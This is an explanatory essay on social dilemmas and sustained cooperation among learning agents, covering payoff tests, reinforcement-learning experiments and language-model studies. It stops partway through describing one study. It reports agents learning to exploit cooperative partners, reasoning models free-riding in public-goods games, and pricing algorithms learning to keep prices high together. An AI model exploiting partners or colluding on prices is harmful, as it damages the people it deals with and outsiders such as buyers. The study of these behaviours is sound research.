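# Why sustained cooperation among learning agents matters where self-interest and collective welfare conflict

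## Mixed-motive interactions and agents that learn

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party can gain by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. For example, two farmers who irrigate from the same well can each harvest more by pumping more, but the well refills slowly, and if both pump heavily, both end the season with less than if they had held back. Fishers on a shared lake, drivers on a crowded road and traders who could cheat each other face the same conflict. Increasingly, one or more of the parties is a computer program that learns from experience, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked how to build such programs to do well in these situations.

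Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, classifies interactions by how far the parties' interests agree. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase have a pure common interest, because whatever helps one helps the other, and their only difficulty is coordinating. Chess is pure conflict, or "zero-sum", because one player's win is the other's loss. Most dealings between people are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller haggling over a used bicycle both prefer a sale to no sale, but every euro off the price is a gain for the buyer and an equal loss for the seller. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive interactions in which each party is also tempted to act in a way that harms the group, and identifying one requires looking carefully at the payoffs.

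AI research long concentrated on settings of pure conflict or pure common interest. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) observed that much of the work on multiple learning agents dealt with either zero-sum games such as poker or coordination games in which nobody had a reason to cheat. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected much research to keep focusing on pure common interest, and called for more work on mixed motives, "where problems of trust, deception, and commitment arise".

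### Two farmers and one well

The simplest model of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players with two choices each. Suppose each farmer decides at the start of a season whether to pump lightly or heavily, without knowing what the other will do. To pump lightly is to cooperate, that is, to act for the joint benefit at some cost to oneself. To pump heavily is to defect, to take the private gain at the other's expense. The harvests, in tonnes, are these, with the first farmer's figure first:

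| | Second farmer pumps lightly | Second farmer pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer pumps lightly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First farmer pumps heavily | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs R (both cooperate, here 3), T (defect on a cooperator, 4), S (cooperate with a defector, 1) and P (both defect, 2). Any game in which T > R > P > S poses the same dilemma. If the neighbour pumps lightly, a farmer gets 4 tonnes by pumping heavily and 3 by pumping lightly. If the neighbour pumps heavily, the farmer gets 2 or 1. Heavy pumping therefore brings the farmer one extra tonne whatever the neighbour does, but reduces the neighbour's harvest by two. If both farmers reason this way, they harvest 4 tonnes in total instead of the 6 they would have harvested if both had pumped lightly.

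Heavy pumping by both farmers is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Light pumping by both is not an equilibrium, because either farmer could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to heavy pumping.

The totals of 4 and 6 include only the two farmers' payoffs. If a village drinks from the same groundwater, its gains and losses are also part of collective welfare, even though the village is not a player in the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as whatever maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs, so their results do not account for effects on outsiders.

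Farmers meet again next year. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened before. How much this helps cooperation depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. Suppose each farmer pumps lightly until the other pumps heavily, and from then on always pumps heavily (Grim Trigger). If both keep pumping lightly, each farmer's payoffs are worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ..., which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A farmer who cheats this season gets 4 now and 2 in every later season, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is at least 1/2. So two farmers who value next season's harvest at half of this season's or more have no reason to cheat, and their restraint is an equilibrium. A farmer about to sell the land may well value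 next season's harvest at less than half.

But heavy pumping in every season is also an equilibrium, at any value of δ. A farmer who expects the other to pump heavily whatever happens can only lose by holding back. Repetition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the players will reach.

### Programs as players

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to experience. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. In self-play, learning agents, often copies of one program, train by playing against each other, so each adapts to a partner that is also changing. Self-play has produced very strong players of zero-sum games, where a better opponent is simply a harder test.

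A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague, whereas an agent could in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). An agent learns during training, and what it reads in use can also change its behaviour. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's announcement of its personal agent, describes the agent as "learning from conversations".

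Agents need memory to learn to cooperate. An agent that sees only how much water is in the well today cannot reward restraint or respond to cheating from last season. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in the two video games they used, agents cannot maintain cooperation if they act only on the current screen, because it doesn't show how their partner behaved earlier. Giving the agents a memory makes cooperation possible, but they can still end up in the equilibrium where both always defect.

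### The argument for building cooperative agents

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) the political scientist Robert Axelrod posed a practical question: since social dilemmas are so common, how should a person behave in one? Lerer and Peysakhovich, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, took up the question for machines in a paper they first circulated in 2017. They wanted to know how to construct a single agent that does well in a dilemma with a partner it has not met before. Much earlier work had asked something else, namely where a whole population of learners would settle. Their case for the project runs in five steps:

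1. Interactions that set self-interest against the welfare of others are common.
2. Artificial agents increasingly take part in them.
3. Agents trained only for their own reward often fail to keep cooperating.
4. It is possible to build agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them.
5. Developers should therefore build such agents.

The first four are claims of fact. The fifth is a recommendation, and the other four are not enough to support it. It also assumes that the cooperation is good for the people it affects, that changing the agent is a better remedy than changing the rules under which agents meet, and that the agent's owner, the person or firm it acts for, has some reason to want a cooperative agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered maximising the joint payoff a natural goal in symmetric games like theirs, but they acknowledged that people also care about local norms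 and how the gains are divided, so a designer working on another case would have to choose the goal afresh.

Dafoe and colleagues offer the widest survey for the first premise, with examples that range from highway driving and scheduling meetings to commerce and pandemic preparedness. Their category is broader than the social dilemma because it includes any situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, even when everyone wants the same thing and the only obstacle is misunderstanding. Social dilemmas are therefore at most as common as cooperation problems in their sense. Some of their examples clearly do involve a temptation to gain at others' expense. For instance, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind, but would gladly let them pass if they could promise not to take the space.

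### How widely agents act for people

The original paper contains little about the second premise. Dafoe and colleagues stated it explicitly in 2020, largely as a forecast that machine agents would "often act on behalf of particular humans" and affect others by doing so. By late 2026, products on sale fit this description.

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can read its user's email, book travel, negotiate and pay with the user's card, and it asks before doing anything consequential. OpenAI opened its personal agents, dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as looking for a cheaper internet contract, starting a refund request once the user approves, and helping to rearrange shifts at a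 volunteer event. The last is a small mixed-motive interaction, because all the volunteers want the event to run but some shifts are worse than others. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists meetings and travel arrangements among the tasks. Companies were already using agents to negotiate supplier contracts in July, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

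In *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents represented both sides of each trade. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with the company's model, Claude, about their tastes, and sent an agent to haggle with their colleagues' agents. The agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has since turned to law firms to learn how a lawyer defends a client without crushing the other side.

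Use of shopping agents is growing very fast from a very low base. Forter, a payments-security company, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agent-placed orders across its merchant network between 26 and 30 November were at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent-placed order was worth $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Cheq, a firm that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, though Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, notes that agents remained a small fraction. On Black Friday, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (under 0.02%), according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*.

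Agents' limited competence and people's limited trust in them both hold the figure down. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the payments company Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. It also reports that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

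The second premise is therefore right about the direction of change, but in retail it is still weak about the amount. Orders are also a rather poor measure for this argument, because an agent that buys a television at the listed price has no meaningful opportunity to cooperate with or cheat anyone. Negotiated contracts, refunds and shared schedules are much more relevant to the premise, but counts of orders and web visits provide little information about them.

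### Cooperation reached and cooperation sustained

The third premise is that selfishly trained agents often fail to *keep* cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it in a game they call Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. Picking up any coin earns a point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose two points, the same gain and loss as at the well.

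They trained agents by self-play under two reward schemes, 100 times. Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to grab every coin, while those rewarded for the sum of both players' points learned to leave coins of the other player's colour alone. In test games, pairs trained on the summed reward averaged 68 points each, and pairs trained on their own points averaged 2.

Cooperation is easy enough to reach if one designer controls both players and trains them on a shared reward, but it lasted only as long as the partner had the same training. Against an agent that always cooperated, a partner could earn 41 points more by grabbing everything than by cooperating, while the cooperator did 58 points worse than if it had defected too. When Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a new, selfish learner against a permanent cooperator, it learned to exploit the cooperator. Their remedy, which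 the fourth premise rests on, was an agent modeled on the old strategy tit-for-tat, which withdraws cooperation when its partner profits from defecting and later offers it again. Learners paired with that agent in Coins came to cooperate.

Sustained cooperation is therefore cooperation that lasts while the agents keep learning, meet new partners and could gain by defecting. Suppose both farmers pump lightly for three seasons, one switches to heavy pumping in the fourth, and the other follows from the fifth. After ten seasons, with no discounting, the one who switched first has harvested 25 tonnes and the other 22. Each would have harvested 30 if restraint had lasted, and 20 if it had never begun. Most of the benefit of lasting restraint comes in the later seasons, and a test that stopped after the third would have shown no problem.

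Agents that trade for people face this over many deals with many partners. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test in which language-model buyers and sellers trade repeatedly, records who owns what and who has promised what, because a seller can promise the same item to two buyers in negotiations that each look reasonable in isolation. Partners can also change without notice. When Anthropic re-ran its book market dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. An owner who upgrades an agent may therefore be sending a different negotiator to people who had learned to deal with the old one.

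## How to tell whether an interaction is a social dilemma

A bad collective result does not prove that the parties face a social dilemma. People and programs also do badly together because they misunderstand each other or have not learned the task. To find out, an analyst has to work out what each party gains and loses under each combination of choices, which takes four steps:

1. List the players, meaning everyone whose choices affect the result, and then everyone else who bears the consequences.
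2. Name a cooperative and a selfish course of action for each player.
3. Estimate the four payoffs R, T, S and P, in a unit the players care about.
4. Apply the tests below. If the players differ, each has its own four payoffs, and the tests must hold for each of them.

The two farmers at the well are the players. The villagers who drink the same groundwater also belong on the list, because cooperation between players can harm outsiders.

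### The payoff tests

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the standard tests. Three conditions must all hold:

- R > P: a player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: the players' total is larger when both cooperate than when one defects on the other.

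Players must also have at least one of two motives to defect. Greed, T > R, means a player does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating. Fear, P > S, means a player facing a defector does better by defecting too.

The two farmers' interaction passes every test, but fairly small changes to the payoffs alter the result. Suppose a farmer who has held back can complain to the water board about a neighbour who has pumped heavily, and the board fines the neighbour 1.5 tonnes. T falls from 4 to 2.5. P stays at 2, because a farmer who has also pumped heavily cannot complain. If the board gives 1.2 tonnes of the fine to the farmer who complained, S rises from 1 to 2.2.

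| Test | No fine (T = 4, S = 1) | Fine (T = 2.5, S = 1) | Fine and compensation (T = 2.5, S = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 2, yes | 3 > 2, yes | 3 > 2, yes |
| R > S | 3 > 1, yes | 3 > 1, yes | 3 > 2.2, yes |
| 2R > T + S | 6 > 5, yes | 6 > 3.5, yes | 6 > 4.7, yes |
| Greed: T > R | 4 > 3, yes | 2.5 < 3, no | 2.5 < 3, no |
| Fear: P > S | 2 > 1, yes | 2 > 1, yes | 2 < 2.2, no |
| Result | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | No dilemma |

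With the fine alone, greed disappears but fear remains. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each farmer now wants to do whatever the other does, so light pumping by both is an equilibrium, and so is heavy pumping by both. If the neighbour pumps lightly with probability p, a farmer can expect 1 + 2p tonnes from light pumping and 2 + 0.5p from heavy pumping, so light pumping is better only when p is above two-thirds. A conversation might be enough to give the farmers the confidence in each other that they lack.

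When the compensation is added as well, light pumping pays more whatever the neighbour does. If both farmers still pumped heavily, there would have to be another reason, such as that they hadn't heard about the fine.

Greed can also occur without fear, as it would at the well if T were 3.5 and S were 2.2. This is the game of Chicken, in which each player would like to be the only defector but would rather cooperate alone than have both defect. The condition 2R > T + S excludes cases in which the players would do better by taking turns defecting. If T were 4 and S were 2.2, the farmers would harvest 6.2 tonnes in total when only one of them pumped heavily, and 6 when both held back. Their best joint plan would be to alternate, so it would be a mistake to call constant restraint "cooperation". *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) traces the condition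 to a 1965 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which added it to rule out such turn-taking.

Researchers disagree about whether a stag hunt is a social dilemma. According to Fatima and colleagues, the psychologist Robyn Dawes originally required that each player do better by defecting whatever the other does, a condition the stag hunt doesn't meet. Much of the later literature follows a looser definition from 1983 that includes both the stag hunt and Chicken. For someone judging a particular case, the label matters less than whether players are tempted to defect by fear or by greed, because reassurance can remove fear but won't stop a greedy player from cheating a partner it fully trusts.

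### When cooperating takes many steps

A payoff table treats cooperation as a single choice, but restraint at a real well consists of hundreds of decisions about when to run the pump and for how long. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, point out that there may be no one moment in such a sequence that separates cooperation from defection. The labels "cooperative" and "defecting" apply to a player's whole policy, meaning the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

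Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the payoff tests to policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Agents trained where apples were plentiful and removal was short rarely fired, while those trained where apples were scarce and removal was long fired often. The researchers then matched peaceful and aggressive agents in every combination and averaged the scores to estimate R, T, S and P. Most versions of Gathering that passed the tests were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The same procedure in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

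These estimates depend on which agents are classed as cooperators and which as defectors. Aggression varies by degree, so the researchers had to choose cut-offs, and different ones could have given different payoffs. The same problem arises in real cases, so it is worth repeating the estimate with a milder and a harsher version of the selfish behaviour. The four payoffs also don't measure how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming the beam takes skill, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill.

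Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid cut-offs by starting from the policies that maximise the players' joint payoff. They define a social dilemma as a game in which no such cooperative policies form an equilibrium, so if one player commits to always cooperating, the other can profit at its expense. The original well meets this definition, even when the farmers face each other every season. Two farmers who both play Grim Trigger harvest as much as two who always cooperate, but their policies are not fully cooperative because they include a threat to pump heavily after a breach. The stag hunt does not meet the definition, since nobody gains by cheating a partner who always holds back.

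This definition also suggests a practical test for games too complicated to solve on paper. Researchers can train a selfish learner against a partner that always cooperates, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins, and check whether it learns to exploit that partner. If it does, the game is a dilemma, but a failure to exploit doesn't rule one out, because the learner may have missed the opportunity.

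### How strong the temptation is

The tests so far give a yes or a no. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how far individual and group interests diverge. In its model, the players sign a binding contract under which each keeps a fraction s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest fraction that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to remove the dilemma.

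At the well, each farmer keeps s of their own harvest and receives 1 − s of the neighbour's. If the neighbour pumps lightly, the farmer ends up with:

- 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by pumping lightly
- 4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 3s by pumping heavily

Light pumping is better when 3 > 1 + 3s, which means when s is below 2/3. If the neighbour pumps heavily, the farmer ends up with:

- 1s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s by pumping lightly
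- 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 by pumping heavily

Light pumping is again better when s is below 2/3. The two results agree because the farmer always gains one tonne by pumping heavily, and the neighbour always loses two. The farmer keeps s tonnes of the gain and bears 2(1 − s) tonnes of the loss, and these are equal when s is 2/3.

At exactly two thirds, the farmers are indifferent. The paper's formula requires a strict preference for cooperation, so s has to stay below two thirds, though Willis and colleagues report the boundary itself as the level. In their example, R is 3, T is 4, S is 0 and P is 1. A player who defects gains 1 and the other loses 3, so the same calculation gives their published answer of 3/4.

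Adding players usually lowers the level, because each player then holds a smaller share in any one of the others. The level is 3/5 in two three-player versions of that example. In one of these versions, each player's choice affects only one other player, so each player can still keep 3/4 by giving a share only to the player whose choice affects it.

The measure does not work for the stag hunt that the fine created. Willis and colleagues count a game as a dilemma only if each player's cooperation raises the total whatever the others do, but here a lone cooperator lowers the total harvest from 4 tonnes to 3.5. So even if the farmers split everything equally, one whose neighbour pumps heavily would get 1.75 tonnes by holding back and 2 by pumping.

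*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses a different measure that does cover this case. Each player adds some multiple of the group's total to its own payoff, and the selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium. For the original well it is 1, because 3 + 6 then equals 4 + 5. For the stag hunt it is 0, since restraint by both is already an equilibrium. The paper's formula, (T − R)/(2R − T), is right only when S is 0, so for the well one has to subtract a tonne from every payoff first. A score of 0 means that greed does not stop the farmers from cooperating, but they may still fail to cooperate for other reasons.

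Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level in three simulated worlds too complex to solve on paper. They first trained agents without sharing, to let them settle into selfish habits, and then increased the shared portion in stages. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward, over five training runs, was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

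In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. The group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%, so the self-interest level is between 29% and 33%. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some of the seven agents spend time cleaning a river, and the level is between 25% and 29%. After training with shared rewards, one Clean Up agent cleaned full-time, picking no apples and receiving part of the reward for those the others picked.

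These levels are much lower than the farmers' two thirds because there are more players. An agent in a group of seven that keeps 29% of its own reward receives about 12% of every other agent's, so one of its own apples is worth about 2.5 times as much to it as someone else's. For the farmers at their limit, the ratio is 2. By this measure, Commons Harvest (2.5 to 3) is a slightly milder dilemma than the well, and Clean Up (2 to 2.5) is about as hard or a little milder.

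The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it looks like one. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, because the benefit of green ones arrived too late for them to learn the connection. Sharing rewards did not help. Someone who saw only the low scores could easily have diagnosed a social dilemma and prescribed cooperative agents, but the agents had not found their own best strategy.

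### How common mixed motives are

The case for cooperative agents begins with the claim that such interactions are common. Dafoe and colleagues support this claim by counting two-player games. If each player has two choices and ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Dafoe and colleagues add that with a third player, some pair almost always has a reason to cooperate, if only against the remaining player.

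This counts types of payoff table. It would show how often real interactions are mixed-motive only if every type occurred equally often, and there is no reason to expect that. People choose many of their interactions, and they seek out ones that benefit both sides. About the real world, Dafoe and colleagues say only that they "believe" pure conflict is relatively rare.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the mixed setting as placing no restrictions on the agents' goals, so it includes almost anything short of perfect agreement or perfect opposition. Social dilemmas are a much smaller group. If the payoffs are the same from either player's position and neither player ranks two outcomes equally, there are 12 distinct payoff tables, and three of them are dilemmas by the definition that Fatima and colleagues use.

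Better evidence would come from sampling real interactions. *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (Columbus, Molho et al., 2020) did this for people. Over one week, 139 couples reported on 6,766 situations with their partner, and another 284 people reported on 7,248 situations with anyone. Participants saw their interests as corresponding in most situations, and partners who described the same situation largely agreed. Conflict was rare even between strangers, with participants rating only 13% of 728 such situations as more conflicting than corresponding (Van Lange and Columbus, 2021, *Vitamin S*).

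These surveys support the belief that pure conflict is rare, and suggest that sharp dilemmas are less common in daily life than the literature on cooperation implies. But respondents gave impressions instead of payoffs, and they described the last situation they had experienced with someone else. A driver who adds to a traffic jam or a fisher who thins out a stock harms many people without dealing with any of them, so the method probably misses the dilemmas that involve the most people. Group size also matters for the tests. *The prevalence of dyads in social life* (Peperkoorn, Becker and colleagues, 2020) found that 52.6% of 7,200 everyday social situations involved exactly two people, and a two-player table does not directly fit the rest.

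Fatima and colleagues list overfishing, deforestation, traffic, internet congestion and pricing algorithms as social dilemmas. Willis and colleagues add the routine use of antibiotics on farm animals, which benefits the farmer but spreads resistance. These lists show that dilemmas occur where the stakes are high, but they cannot show what share of interactions are dilemmas, because the compilers set out to find dilemmas. For artificial agents, the most useful evidence would be a random sample of their actual interactions, with the four payoffs estimated and the stakes recorded for each.

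## Whether learning agents keep cooperating on their own

A selfish agent can do well by cooperating if its partner responds to its behavior. Learning agents often fail to discover this because their partners do not yet respond early in training. Both sides therefore learn to defect before they can learn anything else. Language models start with far more knowledge of how people cooperate, but whether they keep cooperating varies widely between models.

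### When cooperation pays

The earlier calculation for the well showed that a farmer whose neighbour plays Grim Trigger has no reason to cheat if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The same comparison works for any payoffs. Cheating brings an extra T − R once, but it costs R − P in every later season. One tonne in every later season is worth δ/(1 − δ) tonnes today, so cooperating pays at least as well as cheating when

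(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the well example, this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, as before. If cheating a restrained neighbour yielded 4.5 tonnes instead of 4, the farmer would need a discount factor of at least 0.6.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. If a game has a 5% chance of ending after each round, and the players don't otherwise mind waiting, δ is 0.95. If both players know in advance which round is the last, selfish players will defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens, cooperating in the round before brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow it strictly, and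 neither do most language models.

### Why a learner may miss it

The threshold applies when an agent's partner already rewards restraint and punishes cheating. At the start of training, neither agent has such a partner. Suppose neither remembers earlier seasons, and the first pumps lightly with probability p and the second with probability q. The first agent's expected harvest is then 2 + 2q − p tonnes. Whatever q is, heavy pumping brings it one more tonne than light pumping, so each update from experience pushes it towards defection. The same holds for its neighbour.

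The two agents' total harvest is 4 + p + q. If both start by choosing at random, their expected total is 5 tonnes, and it falls towards 4 as they learn. Each agent's restraint would have given the other agent two tonnes, but that gain never appears in the reward of the agent that shows restraint.

Memory makes a better result possible. An agent that remembers only the last season can be in four situations, depending on what each side did, and its policy sets the probability of pumping lightly in each. These policies include tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger. But if the neighbour still pumps at random, heavy pumping earns one tonne more in all four situations, so the agent gets no benefit from remembering. For cooperation to develop, both agents would have to start responding to each other before they learned to defect.

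Experimenting makes this harder. Reinforcement learners try some actions at random to find out what works, and under Grim Trigger a single experiment with heavy pumping ends cooperation for good. If each farmer experiments this way in one season out of twenty, the chance that neither does so in ten seasons is only 36%.

The equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. A simple case shows how patience affects its size. Suppose a farmer believes that the neighbour plays Grim Trigger with probability r and otherwise always pumps heavily. Playing Grim Trigger loses the farmer one tonne if the neighbour always pumps heavily, and gains (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) tonnes if the neighbour plays Grim Trigger too. It is the better choice when r is above (1 − δ)/δ, which is two-thirds for a δ of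 0.6 but only one-ninth for a δ of 0.9. Patient farmers therefore need little trust when these are the only two policies. Real learners have to search among a great many, and Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that constant defection then often has the larger basin because it is simple.

Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that two agents learning as a pair cannot escape mutual defection the way an evolving population can. Biologists have found that where successful strategies multiply, a few tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors, because each loses only one round to a defector but gains for many rounds when it meets another tit-for-tat player. In a learning pair, neither agent will ever meet a ready-made tit-for-tat player.

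The partner is also learning, which makes an agent's past experience partly out of date. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on an action in a given situation having the same average result over time, and a partner whose behaviour changes can alter that result. If restraint failed early on, the agent may stop trying it and never find out that its partner would now reciprocate.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

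Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied this problem in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* using Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. They chose it because it needs no model of the environment and can learn during play, which suits repeated games against an unknown opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich cite their study as evidence that memory alone does not ensure cooperation. Although learning agents tend strongly to drift towards defection, Q-learners have come to cooperate in some experiments with the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in others, and pricing algorithms that use the same method have learned to keep prices high together.

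By 2017 researchers could train neural networks in richer worlds such as Gathering, the apple-picking game described earlier. Leibo and colleagues trained each agent in it independently for 40 million steps. Hitting a rival with the beam earned no direct reward, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself. Differences in aggression between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often an agent fired, the agent almost always fired more.

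More patient agents defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack, the opposite of what one might expect from the threshold. Leibo and colleagues suggest that attacking a rival in Gathering brings a reward only later, when the attacker can collect apples undisturbed. The agents also chose their actions from what they could currently see, so they could do little to reward a partner for earlier restraint, and patience supports cooperation only if restraint is rewarded later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

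Training on a larger store of past experience reduced defection in Gathering by helping agents dodge the beam, and in Wolfpack by giving them more chances to learn to hunt together. Some wolves met first and then chased the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

In an appendix, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the theory more directly, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator received w, and the cooperator lost 1.5w. The agents remembered the previous round, began as if both had just cooperated, and faced a 5% chance of the game ending after each round. They learned by policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts a policy slightly to raise its expected reward.

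With those payoffs, the threshold for Grim Trigger is (w − 1)/w. If the chance of stopping is the only reason to discount, cooperation can be an equilibrium for any w up to 20. Yet the agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the temptation was too low for the game to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, as when w was 0.5. On the payoffs Lerer and Peysakhovich give, that case is a stag hunt, because a player facing a defector would still lose 0.75 by cooperating. They describe cooperation as the dominant choice there, which doesn't match those payoffs. Removing greed was enough for these learners to cooperate, even though they still had some reason for fear.

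This test is strong evidence that selfishly trained agents often fail to cooperate, because the conditions were favourable and people find cooperative strategies in comparable games. But it covers only one family of learning methods, with a very short memory. Selfish reward alone does not prevent cooperation, since the Coins learners cooperated when they had a tit-for-tat partner.

### Language models that reason

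Before a language model plays its first round, it has been trained on a great deal of text about fairness, revenge and game theory. In the experiments that follow, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, and it adapts only in response to the history of the game. The pressure on reinforcement learners to defect is therefore absent during play, though developers could bring it back by training a model on its own payoffs.

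*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether reasoning makes models more selfish. In its public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a common project. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the four players. A player who contributes therefore loses 50 points by doing so, but the group gains 100.

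OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-off games. When Li and Shirado had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, the rate fell to 33%. They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
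|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude row compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on, and the drop there is small. The other rows compare separate models, which may also differ in their training. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning.

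Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups made up only of GPT-4o kept contributing almost every time and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. These totals appear to count the gains from contributing, which could reach 4,000 at most. In groups with two of each model, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on others' contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and the group's contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

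Free-riding was the selfish choice in the one-off game but a poor one over ten rounds. A player earns 250 points by keeping its money while the other three contribute, 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. If the others would stop contributing after one defection, contributing earns at least as much as defecting whenever δ is at least (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), or one-third. The o1 groups therefore probably did badly even if judged only by their own earnings.

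Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined a group either with or without the power to reward and punish fellow members, and then decided how much to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them evenly within the group, so in a group of all seven, each token contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

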